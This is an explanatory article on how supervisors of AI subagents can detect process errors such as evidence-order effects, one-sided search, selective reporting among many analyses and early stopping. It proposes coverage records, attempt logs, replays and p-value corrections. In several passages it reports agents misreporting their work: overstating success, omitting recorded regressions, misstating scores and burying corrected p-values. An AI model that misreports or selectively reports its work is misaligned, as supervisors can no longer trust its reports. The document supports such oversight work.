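# What AI subagents should report so that supervisors can detect errors in how the work was done

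## Subagents, their reports and the errors a result does not show

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools in a loop. It runs a search or a command, reads the result and chooses the next step. Many products now let one agent hand parts of its task to other agents. By March 2026, several makers of coding agents had documented this pattern (Willison, 2026).

The orchestrator is the agent that divides a task, delegates the parts and combines the results. A subagent works separately on one bounded part and returns a report, usually a short text. The supervisor is whoever must judge the subagent's work, often the orchestrator but sometimes a separate reviewing model or a human. A trace is the full, ordered record of the run behind a report, including messages, tool calls, tool results, files and written reasoning. The harness is the software that runs the agent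 and executes its tool calls, and it can log those calls without the agent's help.

### The default hand-off

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the main agent delegates a task by writing a brief for a new subagent. According to Anthropic, the subagent usually also starts with its own standing instructions, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. It does not have the earlier conversation or the files the main agent has already read, unless it is a fork, which copies the whole conversation so far. *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on the same software, therefore advises putting every file path, error message and decision the subagent will need into the brief. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, a blog post on how the company built its research product, quotes its engineers as saying that the brief should also include an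 objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for the task.

The subagent then works in its own context window, the text that a model can take into account at once, where its searches, file reads and failed commands accumulate. When it finishes, "only its final message returns to the parent", according to Anthropic. The parent may summarise that message for the user, unless the developer tells it to pass the text on verbatim.

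OpenAI offers developers much the same arrangement. A root agent creates subagents, and each subagent's final answer goes straight to its parent. Messages between agents appear in the developer's log only in encrypted form.

A subagent returns far less text than it reads. In Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulated coding session, the main agent sends a brief of 120 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a result of 420 tokens, with a small trailer giving token counts and duration. The ratio is steeper on larger jobs. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000.

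Claude Code saves each subagent's transcript in a separate file and deletes it after 30 days by default. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can open a subagent's thread and read it. But the orchestrator works from the subagent's final message, and the default hand-off does not direct the orchestrator to the transcript. Claude Code scans each final report for security before the main agent reads it. The scan looks for text that imitates the system's own messages or mentions permission settings, so it does not detect a badly researched answer.

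### Why so little comes back

Subagents' reports are deliberately short. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a page on the ideas behind delegation in Codex, gives two reasons to keep raw output away from the main agent. One is "context pollution", where useful information gets buried under test logs and exploratory notes. The other is "context rot", a decline in performance as a conversation fills with less relevant detail. Anthropic describes the same limit as an "attention budget". The model relates every token to every other, so n tokens make n² pairs, and its ability to track those relations weakens as the text grows.

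Subagents can also work in parallel, so several can examine separate parts of a codebase, or separate explanations of a fault, in roughly the time the slowest one needs. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* adds that the missing context can help in code review, because a subagent that never saw how the code was written does not inherit the assumptions behind it.

Subagents can keep the main conversation short, which makes it faster and less expensive, and a developer can send simple jobs to cheaper models. But each subagent makes its own model calls and does its own tool work, so the total cost rises. Willison quotes 2025 figures from Anthropic in which multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats. Anthropic recommends staying in a single conversation for a quick fix or for steps that each depend on the one before.

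So a supervisor cannot ask for the whole trace by default, because that would put everything delegation had kept out of the main context back into it. Even a modest addition to each report takes up space in that context.

### A tutoring programme and six points

In an invented example used throughout, an orchestrator is preparing a briefing on schools and asks a subagent whether a tutoring programme raises reading scores. The subagent answers "yes, by about 6 points". It cites three articles and a statistical model with p = 0.03, meaning that if the programme made no difference, a result at least this strong would turn up about 3% of the time.

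The trace holds a good deal more:

- The subagent ran 14 searches, which returned 40 results, and it opened 5 documents.
- It fitted 12 statistical models and reported one.
- One dataset failed to load, and the subagent went on without it.
- The three cited articles all rest on a single press release.

Every sentence in the report may be true. The reported model did give about 6 points, and the articles exist and agree with it. The programme may even work. But a supervisor who knew how the subagent reached its answer would trust it less, and the default hand-off includes none of that information. In Claude Code, the supervisor might infer from the trailer that the run was long, but could just as easily take that as a sign of thoroughness.

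### Errors that come from the process

A process-induced error is a wrong or overconfident result caused by how the work was done, which the result alone may not reveal. A correct result can still be overconfident. If the tutoring programme does add 6 points, the subagent's answer is right, but its evidence is much weaker than it looks. An orchestrator that weighs this answer against another subagent's will give it too much weight.

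Mistakes that are visible in the output are easier to catch. If the subagent had written "60 points" beside a quoted table that showed 6, anyone could have found the error by reading the report. Code that fails its tests is another example. To catch these mistakes, the supervisor needs the output and a way to check it, and can ignore how the subagent produced the output.

An experiment on data analysis shows how badly that kind of check can fail. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, each with a real dataset. The instructions told every agent to analyse the data rigorously, but a short paragraph in them assigned each agent one of two opposing beliefs. Each agent fitted 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The two groups systematically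 reached different conclusions from the same data, often opposite ones. Reviewing agents, given a structured summary of each chosen analysis about as detailed as a published paper, found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 analyses (86%). Pass rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

A majority of human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40 analyses, though the experts often disagreed, so that figure is uncertain. The assigned beliefs also make this a harsher test than most subagents will face. But the reviewers' difficulty does not depend on those beliefs. They could judge whether the chosen model was defensible, but they could not see the 99 others the agent had passed over.

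A subagent deceives if it knows that its three articles share one source and calls them independent in order to persuade. A broad range of misreporting lies between deception and honest error. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) defines unfaithful reporting as false or unsupported claims by an agent about its own actions and results, regardless of motive. The study collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was inaccurate or unsupported. Of 339 such claims, 69.3% overstated how far the task had succeeded.

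A supervisor can distinguish these cases by comparing the report with the trace. If the two contradict each other, the subagent misreported, though the contradiction does not show whether it did so intentionally. If they are consistent but the trace gives reason to trust the answer less, the fault is in the process.

A single report can contain both false statements and omissions. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had stayed at zero in every round of its work, but its own development record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four regressions, or drops in performance, that it had recorded for the version it delivered. A supervisor could read the report closely without suspecting this omission. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that data-analysis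 agents sometimes select their results strongly while claiming not to, and sometimes do not select at all.

### The main kinds

Five kinds of process-induced error come up again and again:

- Order of evidence: what the subagent meets first shapes what it makes of the rest.
- One-sided search: it looks mainly for support for one answer, or leaves the opposing documents unopened.
- Selection among attempts: it tries several analyses and reports the one whose result looks best.
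- Early stopping: it answers before it has enough evidence.
- Lost qualifications: doubts and failures that it met along the way are missing from the report.

Controlled experiments have found both order effects and one-sided search in agents. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had ten models search small collections of fictional documents for known answers. Swapping two documents on the first page of results, so that the one supporting the wrong answer came first, made nine of the models adopt that answer more often, by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. In other trials, the agent received a wrong hypothesis along with the question. The accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna fell by 43.5 points, and documents that contradicted the hypothesis appeared in its search results far less often. Three of the Claude models hardly changed. The documents were only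 about a sentence long and the agents could make few tool calls, so the effects may differ in size in real research. The finding still matters for delegation, because an orchestrator that mentions the answer it expects also gives the subagent a hypothesis.

Selection is the easiest of the five to quantify. Suppose the tutoring programme has no effect and the 12 models are independent tests. The chance that at least one gives p = 0.03 or lower is 1 − 0.97¹², or about 31%. Models fitted to the same data aren't fully independent, so the real figure is probably lower, but nobody can estimate it without knowing that there were 12. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) calls the AI-assisted version of this problem "invisible forking" and argues that it leaves no auditable record by default. That claim is too strong for a product like Claude Code, which keeps a transcript for some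 weeks, but it is true of the report, which is what the supervisor reads.

Early stopping seems to be common, at least among some agents. *DoGBench* (2026), a study of how well agents write documentation, cites an earlier benchmark, SeekBench, which tested search agents that had been through reinforcement learning. In 76.5% of runs, those agents gave an answer before they had found enough evidence for it. A harness can detect when a subagent stops because it has reached its turn limit, and Claude Code marks the output as partial in that case. But a subagent that stops because it decides it has seen enough returns an ordinary report that looks finished.

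Qualifications can be lost at several points. If a subagent's context window fills up during a long run, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can lose subtle details whose importance becomes clear only later. A note that a dataset failed to load could be lost this way before the subagent starts its report. The subagent could also leave the note out of the report, or the parent could omit it when summarising the report for someone else.

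The case of the three articles based on one press release does not fit neatly under any of the five. One-sided search comes closest, since the subagent followed three links and reached only one source. In 2025, human testers of Anthropic's research system noticed a related fault. Early versions kept choosing content farms, which are sites built to rank well in search engines, over more authoritative sources that ranked lower.

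### What a supervisor would need

Different kinds of record would supply the missing facts about the tutoring answer. A coverage record lists what the subagent searched, found, opened, excluded and could not reach, so it would include the 14 searches, the 35 unopened results and the failed dataset. An attempt record lists everything the subagent tried, here the 12 models, and the rule it used to choose the one it reported. Provenance is the record of where a claim or file came from and which steps produced it, and it would trace the three articles back to the press release. An intermediate state is what the subagent had found, believed or produced at some point before the end, and a supervisor would need one to find out whether an early document determined the answer.

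The subagent could write these records itself, or the harness could compile some of them from its log. The records could go in the report or in a file that the report points to. According to OpenAI's Codex setup guide, *Subagents*, a developer who runs a batch of similar tasks can already require every subagent to return a fixed set of fields. One of those fields could be the number of models fitted. The practical question is which of these facts must reach the supervisor, and in what form.

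## Recording the order in which evidence was found

A subagent that searches for evidence finds it one piece at a time, and what it reads early affects what it looks for next. Two subagents given the same question and access to the same documents can therefore return different answers, and a supervisor may find nothing wrong in either report.

The most detailed evidence comes from Xiao and Yu, who tested ten models in 1,000 small "worlds" of 19 to 29 documents each. The people and events were fictional, so no model could answer from memory. The agent could run keyword searches, which returned up to three results with titles and snippets, and could open one document at a time in full. Within each world, the researchers kept the question and documents fixed and changed only the agent's starting conditions: the order of the first results, a history of earlier work, or a hypothesis supplied with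 the question.

### Swapping two search results

One of the questions was "Who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003?" Of the 20 documents in that world, three support the right answer, Ines Ashdown, two support the wrong one, Maren Morrow, and the other 15 are irrelevant. The agent's first search always returns the same three documents: a bulletin naming Morrow, a set of recollections naming Ashdown, and an unrelated biography. The bulletin comes first in one condition, and the recollections come first in the other. The agent can make at most three tool calls in total.

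In one logged run with the bulletin first, Claude Haiku 4.5 searched, opened the bulletin and then opened the recollections, which used up its three calls. It answered that the documents conflicted and named both candidates, which the graders recorded as no choice. The full set of documents favoured Ashdown by three to two, but the agent had read only one on each side. A supervisor who read only its answer might think the evidence was evenly split.

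This swap increased wrong answers in nine of the ten models, by between 7.6 points (GLM-5) and 66 points (MiniMax M2.5). The increase was 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of its runs, which left few answers for the order to change. The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned so many empty responses that even the direction of the swap's effect is uncertain.

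The researchers also gave the models all five relevant documents in full, so they didn't have to search. The order effect then almost vanished, and only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable one, of 7.5 points. The comparison isn't clean, because the models also saw full texts instead of snippets, didn't have to use calls to open them, and got the documents after the first in random order. Supplying all the documents also didn't guarantee a right answer. When a wrong document came first, GLM-5 declined to choose in 140 of 200 worlds.

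### Dead ends and planted hypotheses

In a second experiment, one question was which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. A chain of four documents leads to the answer. Another chain starts from the organising committee and leads to a different organisation, with no link to the answer. Xiao and Yu inserted up to ten searches along this second chain into the agent's history, as if the agent had made them, and told it to continue. Other runs began with ten searches about irrelevant documents, in the same format and of nearly the same length. Xiao and Yu counted the agent as having changed strategy if at least one new search returned mostly documents from the chain that leads to the answer.

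Qwen3-Next changed strategy in 100% of runs with no history, 87% after the neutral searches and 23.5% after the dead-end searches. So 13 points of the drop came from having a long history, and 63.5 points came from its content. Seven other models also changed strategy less often after dead-end work than after neutral work, by 3.6 to 17.4 points. MiniMax M2.5 showed no effect, and the researchers could not run this test on Fable 5.

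The researchers detected no difference when they described the earlier work as a previous assistant's rather than the agent's own. So if an orchestrator gives a stuck task to a fresh subagent and passes on the old notes, the notes may lead the new subagent into the same dead end.

In the third experiment, the agent had to name the author of the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, who was Dagny Vantiel. In some runs, the user said the author was probably Maren Corvane but asked the agent to check. When the user offered this hypothesis, GPT-5.6 Luna lost the most accuracy, but five of the other eight models with usable results also did worse, by between 15.2 points for Haiku 4.5 and 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

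A correct hypothesis raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, so an orchestrator that never mentions its suspicions also loses accuracy when they are correct. The experiment cannot separate a bias towards confirming evidence from deference to the user. Either way, a supervisor first needs to know what the brief said to correct for the effect.

### Where the error enters

Xiao and Yu logged every query, result and opened document, so they could see at which of three points an agent lost the evidence against a wrong hypothesis.

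When the question included the wrong hypothesis, GPT-5.6 Luna retrieved a document contradicting it in only 20.5% of runs, down from 76% without the hypothesis. The share of its queries containing the wrong name rose from 14% to 79%. The search tool matched words, so queries containing the wrong name would tend to return documents about that name, whatever the agent's motive.

Qwen3-Next usually retrieved the contrary evidence but didn't open it. It opened a contrary document in 25.5% of runs, down from 58%. MiniMax M2.5 opened one in about two-thirds of its runs but still gave the wrong answer in 45% of those.

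| Failure | Log entries that reveal it | Clearest case |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary evidence never retrieved | The queries, and the results of each | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Retrieved but not opened | The results, compared with the documents opened | Qwen3-Next |
| Opened but discounted | The documents opened, compared with the answers before and after | MiniMax M2.5 |

The first failure is the hardest to confirm, because a log doesn't show documents that the searches never returned. But a supervisor can notice when every query presupposes the same answer, and can run a neutral query to find out what the subagent missed.

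A high count of opposing documents opened may not show that a subagent worked carefully. In the study's exploratory test of six models, researchers added an instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis. The share of runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol opened contrary documents rose by 39.5 percentage points, and its accuracy rose by 40 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, although it opened them hardly more often. MiniMax M2.5 opened them 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. The count can expose the first two failures, but a model that reads the opposing evidence and discounts it will still have a high count.

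These agents had 3 to 12 tool calls, whereas a working subagent may read long pages over dozens of calls. That would give it more chances to correct an early mistake or build on it. Snippets often revealed a document's claim, so an agent could know about contrary evidence without opening the document.

The sizes of the measured effects also depend on how the test was set up. The order effect for Opus 5 ranged from 7 to 36 points across successive versions of the test. Language models graded the runs and could count a run as adopting the wrong answer when it had only mentioned that answer. Removing the misgraded runs that an audit found lowered Opus 5's main result from 26 points to 23. The direction of the effects is more likely than their size to carry over to other systems.

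The researchers also fabricated the dead-end histories. In a variant without fabricated histories, they rigged the agent's first five searches so that it reached the dead end on its own. Only 12.5% of Qwen3-Next's runs went on long enough to make an unrigged search, compared with 99.5% of Opus 5's. Most models that got that far usually changed direction. So a subagent that reaches a dead end may stop early, as well as keep going the wrong way.

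### Order effects without a search

Xiao and Yu found that order had little effect when they supplied all the evidence at once. Other researchers have found that the order of supplied evidence does have an effect, but they measured different things.

In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) showed language models a few points on an unknown curve, one at a time, and asked them to predict the rest. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for this task, ends in the same state whatever order the points arrive in, but the language models did not. When the least informative points came first, the models stayed confident for longer while learning little.

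Moving a single item can also matter slightly. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) gave models ten experimental results bearing on a biological hypothesis. One strongly supportive result was placed first, fourth, seventh or tenth, while the neutral results around it stayed in the same order. The largest effect, in a model the researchers had trained for the task, was 1.01 decibans in favour of the first position, enough to move an even chance to about 56%. Decibans are a logarithmic unit, and 10 of them multiply the odds by ten. Opus 5 showed an effect of 0.27 decibans in the opposite direction, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no detectable effect. Letting a model reason in writing before it answered reduced the advantage of the first position by about half a deciban.

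These findings are compatible with Xiao and Yu's. Xiao and Yu scored only which of two names a model gave, and a shift of a few percentage points in probability will seldom change that choice. Lei and Cooper also revealed their evidence step by step and did not ask for written reasoning. Another difference is that models have few prior beliefs about fictional worlds. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that models given balanced evidence ended up closer to their existing beliefs when the supporting half came first.

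The set-up closest to delegation is a simulated medical case in which agents share their notes, much as an orchestrator might show one subagent's findings to the next. In *Ask WhAI* (Moore, Kim and colleagues, 2025), specialist agents examined a child who had sudden psychiatric symptoms after an infection, and wrote notes in a shared record. *Ask WhAI* ran the 16 consultations in six orders. The paediatrician agent's belief that infection was the cause varied with the order, and rheumatologists influenced it most when they came early. Early notes kept their influence even when later evidence contradicted them, and hiding them reduced the effect. The study covered only one case, with three runs per order, and reordering the consultations also changed which laboratory tests existed at each point.

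Order also affects human judgment. In *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (1996), family physicians read a case about a patient with a brief neurological disturbance and a history of lung cancer. They thought a transient ischaemic attack, a short stroke-like episode, was less likely when the cancer history came at the end of the case than when it came at the beginning, so the later information weighed more. Because the direction of this effect varies with the model and the setting, a supervisor cannot rely on a standing rule such as "discount whatever came first" and needs to know the order in which evidence was found in each run.

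### What to record

Four things are enough to reconstruct the subagent's path through the evidence:

- the brief, word for word, with any hypothesis, expected answer or notes from earlier work;
- each query and its results, ranked as the subagent saw them, with the snippets;
- the documents opened, in sequence, and any that failed to load;
- the provisional answer, with a confidence, after each important item.

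The first three can come from the harness's log. The harness should save the search results when the search runs, because the same query may return a different ranking a week later. The usual list of sources at the end of a report isn't enough, because it omits the order in which the subagent found them and everything it saw but didn't open.

The subagent has to provide its own provisional answers. A supervisor can ask for one after each important item of evidence, which is an item that is the first to support any answer, is the first to contradict the current answer, or causes the answer to change. On a short run, it's simpler to ask after every document. Without these answers, a supervisor can see that the subagent opened a contrary document, but not whether the document had any effect.

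Asking for a provisional answer takes extra model calls, and an agent that has just stated an answer may stick to it. Moore and colleagues asked their questions outside the main conversation, so neither question nor reply entered the record that the other agents read. A harness can do the same by copying the conversation so far, asking the copy, and then discarding it. The wording of the question should stay the same throughout. When Moore and colleagues asked for a list of ten diagnoses before asking about infection, the paediatrician agent shifted to an infectious cause sooner, with the rest of the simulation unchanged. A supervisor should therefore read a provisional answer only as what the subagent would have replied to that question at that moment.

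For the tutoring programme, suppose the orchestrator had mentioned what it expected to hear. The start of the record might look like this:

| Step | Event | Provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brief: does the programme raise reading scores? We expect it does. | |
| 1 | Search: "tutoring programme reading gains". Results: article A; article B; an evaluation (snippet: "no measurable difference") | |
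| 2 | Opens article A | Yes, 65% |
| 3 | Opens article B | Yes, 80% |
| 4 | Search: "tutoring programme success 6 points". Results: article C; article A | Yes, 80% |
| 5 | Opens article C | Yes, 90% |

The subagent worded its second query as if the answer were already established. It had passed over the evaluation, which was the third result in its first search. Its confidence rose by 25 points because of articles B and C, which repeat the press release behind article A. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* reports that paraphrased copies often persuaded real models about as well as separate documents did. The answer may still be right, but the supervisor now knows to open the evaluation.

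### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists have worked on the same problem for years, partly because of a famous mistake. After the Madrid train bombing, FBI examiners said they were 100% certain that a fingerprint from the scene belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, but it was someone else's. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) recounts that a database search had put Mayfield's print on a ranked list of similar prints. The examiners then compared his print side by side with the one from the scene, without first analysing each alone. They also knew that he was on an FBI watch list, and the examiners who verified the match knew the first examiner's conclusion.

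*Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and Meissner, 2015) proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner analyses the print from the crime scene and writes down its features, with a confidence for each judgment, before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner has to reason from the evidence to the suspect, because a suspect's print can suggest features that the examiner would not otherwise have seen in a smudged print.

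An older version of the method let examiners revise the first analysis freely, provided they documented each change. Dror and colleagues thought this too weak, because documentation makes possible bias easier to see but doesn't prevent it. They suggested limits, such as a cap on the number of changes, or a rule that examiners may add to the first analysis but not delete from it. The limits could also depend on the examiner's recorded confidence. Revising a tentative judgment is easy to justify, but revising a confident one could trigger a blind review by a colleague, or the laboratory could forbid it.

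The same objection applies to a subagent's provisional answers, which show that the answer changed after a certain document but not whether it should have. The forensic procedure also controls when the biasing information arrives, and an orchestrator can do the same with its own hypothesis. The orchestrator leaves the hypothesis out of the first brief and asks for an answer with a confidence level. It then reveals the hypothesis, asks the subagent to check it, and requires a reason for any change. If the answer goes from "unclear, 50%" to "yes, 85%" with no new document in between, the supervisor can attribute the change to the hypothesis. Xiao and Yu did not test this two-step brief, but their results suggest that the first step would avoid some harm and that a correct hypothesis might still help at the second.

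A subagent's search results resemble the ranked list of candidates that a forensic examiner gets from a database search. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that a second analyst run that search and shuffle the candidates before the main examiner sees them. The examiner gets the rankings after the first analysis, and must document and justify any change of mind. A harness could shuffle search results too, but a search engine's ranking also reflects relevance, so a subagent that opens 5 results out of 40 would miss good ones more often. Shuffling only the first few results would reduce this problem.

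A fingerprint examiner also receives a fixed set of materials that somebody else can put in order, while a search agent decides for itself what to look for, more like an investigator at a crime scene. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of research on such investigators, finds it unclear how an expanded version of the method could work there. It recommends that investigators keep systematic records of the information they receive before and during an examination. For a subagent, that information is the brief and the results as they were shown to it.

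### Replaying the run in a different order

A record of the path shows that order could have affected the answer. A supervisor can test whether it did by running the same agent again with the order changed. In the tutoring case, the harness would give a new copy of the subagent the same brief and the same first page of results, but with the evaluation first and article A third. The subagent would then continue freely. Other versions of this test remove the hypothesis from the brief or leave out notes from earlier work.

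The replay should change only the order. In an earlier version of their test, Xiao and Yu inserted a document at the top of the results, and the two conditions showed different documents in 125 of 200 worlds. Counting only the other 75 worlds cut the effect for GPT-5.6 Sol from 28 points to 9.3, but left it about the same for Haiku 4.5. The final version only swaps two positions. On the live web, even a swap that changes nothing else will lead the subagent to new queries, whose results may have changed since the original run. Running both orders side by side on the same day is safer.

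The harness also has to replay some runs unchanged, because an agent may give different answers to the same input. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint examiners also reached a different conclusion 10% of the time when they saw the same prints again. Moore and colleagues stored each response and reused it whenever the input was identical. This reproduces a run exactly but hides the variation, so the harness has to generate new responses to measure it.

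A different answer from one reordered run proves little. Suppose a supervisor makes three runs in each order, and all three in the original order give "yes" while all three in the changed order give "no". If order had no effect, three "yes" and three "no" answers would still split completely by order 10% of the time (2 of 20 possible arrangements). With five runs in each order, the figure falls to about 0.8% (2 of 252). Ten full runs are a lot of work for one answer, so this test suits important conclusions.

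If the answer stays the same, order probably did not determine it, though it may still be wrong. Three articles based on one press release will support "about 6 points" in any order. If the answer changes, the subagent's conclusion depended partly on how the documents happened to be ranked, but the supervisor still doesn't know which version is right. A reasonable next step is to collect the documents from all the runs, including those that no run opened, and give them in full to a model that has done no searching. When Xiao and Yu tested a version of this, nine of the ten models showed no detectable order effect. The model may reply that the documents don't settle the question, as GLM-5 often did, and the orchestrator can then report the finding as unsettled instead of passing on a confident "yes".

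## Recording every attempt, including those not reported

The tutoring subagent also fitted 12 statistical models and reported one, which gave 6 points with p = 0.03. Even if a statistician checked that model and found that the sample was sensible, the controls were standard and the code ran, the result could still mislead. A p-value is valid only if the analyst would have reported the same model whatever the result. If the subagent picked the model because its result looked best, 0.03 overstates the evidence.

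### Twelve chances of a false positive

Researchers usually call a result significant if p is 0.05 or lower. If a programme has no effect, the chance that at least one of 12 independent tests is significant at that level is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A subagent that ran all 12 tests and reported only the best result would therefore report an effect that doesn't exist nearly half the time. With a threshold of 0.03, the chance would be about 31%.

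Because the models share the same data, the true chance of a false positive depends on how similar they are. Two models that differ only in whether they control for class size will tend to give similar p-values, so the second adds little to the risk. If all 12 models always gave the same result, the chance would be 5%, as for a single test. If they were equivalent to about three independent tests, it would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. It could exceed 46% if some models tended to give significant results when others did not, but it can never exceed 12 × 5%, or 60%. A supervisor therefore needs to know how the models differed as well as how many there were.

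A subagent can select its result without meaning to. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* gives the example of a health insurer's analyst who uses an AI assistant to test whether a new approval rule reduced unnecessary scans. The first comparison shows a 3% reduction, which is not statistically significant. Adding controls for age and sex gives 5%, leaving out emergency scans gives 7%, and keeping only continuously enrolled members gives 9%, with p = 0.01. Each change has a good reason, but the analyst reports only the last result.

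### Exploration and selection

The experiment by Miao and colleagues, in which agents with opposing beliefs analysed the same data, shows how such a search develops. There were 20 agents for each belief on each question, and each agent fitted ten models per round and saved them all. The questions concerned immigration and support for welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

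In the first round, agents assigned opposing beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap between the two groups' results grew as the agents used each round's results to decide what to try next. It grew again at the end, when each agent chose one model to report. On every question, the chosen models fitted the assigned beliefs better than the average model from the tenth round.

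The agents' notes show how this happened. Two agents found almost the same small negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting it and planned to control for them. Either response is defensible. The results also depended on how the agents measured immigration. Models that used the share of residents born abroad mostly gave negative results, while models that used recent migration tended to give positive ones, and the pro-immigration agents were more likely to use recent migration.

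Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real relationship. The two groups still reported opposite conclusions. The gap between their estimates was 0.8 percentage points of welfare support for each extra percentage point of immigrant share, compared with 2.0 in the real data.

Checking only the chosen models would have revealed little of this. AI reviewers passed 86% of the 160, and majorities of human reviewers passed 31 of the 40 they saw. A full list of attempts also shows which models the agent tried but didn't choose, though not which models an agent with the opposite belief would have tried.

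### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a measure, the m-value, that compares a reported result with the results of other reasonable analyses of the same data. Let t be the reported result, and let T be the result of an analysis drawn at random from a set of acceptable ones. Then:

m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t)

A p-value reflects how the result would vary if the same analysis were run on new data, while the m-value reflects how it would vary across different analyses of the same data. If 40 out of 1,000 acceptable analyses of the tutoring data gave 6 points or more, the m-value would be 2 × 0.04 = 0.08.

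To estimate it for the immigration question, the researchers ran 60 agents, 20 with each of the two beliefs and 20 with none. The agents produced about 6,000 models, and 4,392 remained after checks and an AI review. The researchers then took the share of these that gave a result at least as extreme as the reported one, and doubled it. The runs cost about $100, and the same models can be reused for any later claim about that question.

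The middle 95% of the acceptable analyses ranged from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one. The researchers also calculated m-values for 897 analyses by human teams, and 13.5% of these fell in the most extreme 5% of the range. Selective reporting would explain that excess. But about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, which may also have made those results look unusual.

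The m-value depends on which analyses are in the comparison set. *Inference after coding agents* points out that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona could make an extreme negative result look ordinary, even though the data are the same. A low m-value doesn't show that a result is wrong, since an unusual analysis may be the best one.

### Asking for a compelling finding

*Inference after coding agents* simulated 100 trials of a programme to help people find work, each with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The study asked four agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" from each trial and invited them to compare outcomes, follow-up times and groups of participants. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time.

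| Agent | Reports led by a significant result | Median number of tests the agent said it ran | Corrected p-value in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 90 | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 312 | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 342 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 378 | 10% |

The last two columns cover only the reports that led with a significant result. In nearly all of these, Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected for the number of tests somewhere in the text. But none of the agents gave the corrected p-value as its headline figure, and few put it near the top. An orchestrator that kept only the first lines would usually have lost the correction.

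The prompt encouraged the agents to select results, so these rates will not apply to every data analysis. But an orchestrator encourages much the same thing when it asks a subagent for the most interesting result in a dataset.

The agents' own corrections were also unreliable. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, so it would raise the tutoring result's p-value from 0.03 to 0.36. It works regardless of how the tests are correlated, but the analyst has to finalise the list of tests before seeing the data. When Sol analysed real data on minimum wages and employment, it counted 26 tests and used a related method to correct its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On random subsamples of the same data, it counted between 6 and 194 tests.

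A valid list would also include the analyses the agent would have reported if the data had looked different. Across the replays in the minimum-wage study, Sol reported 129 different analyses. A long list of attempts should therefore make a supervisor more cautious, but its length isn't a reliable multiplier.

### Correcting the p-value by replay

*Inference after coding agents* offers a correction that measures how much more often the agent chooses an analysis when that analysis gives a favourable result. The correction doesn't depend on counting tests.

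Let u be the reported p-value. If there is no effect and the analyst fixed the analysis in advance, the chance of a p-value of u or lower is simply u. A supervisor needs the same chance among only those cases in which the agent chose this analysis. Bayes' rule gives it:

P(p ≤ u, given chosen) = u × P(chosen, given p ≤ u) ÷ P(chosen)

The last two terms together form the selection multiplier, λ:

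λ = P(chosen, given p ≤ u) ÷ P(chosen)

The corrected p-value is therefore u × λ. If the agent chooses the analysis equally often regardless of the result, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same.

To estimate λ, the harness runs the agent's finished code on many random subsamples of the data. It sorts these into a favourable group, where the code gives a p-value of u or lower, and an unfavourable group with the rest. It then gives subsamples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, with the original brief, and records the rate at which they choose the same analysis, which is a₁ for the favourable group and a₀ for the unfavourable one. If there were no effect, a share u of datasets would be favourable, so P(chosen) = u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀.

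Suppose fresh copies of the tutoring subagent chose the reported model on 30% of favourable subsamples and 5% of unfavourable ones. Then:

- P(chosen) = 0.03 × 0.30 + 0.97 × 0.05 = 0.0575
- λ = 0.30 ÷ 0.0575 ≈ 5.2
- corrected p-value = 0.03 × 5.2 ≈ 0.16

The result would no longer be significant. In the minimum-wage study, the effect was smaller. GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis again on 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of unfavourable ones. λ was therefore 1.72, and the p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.043.

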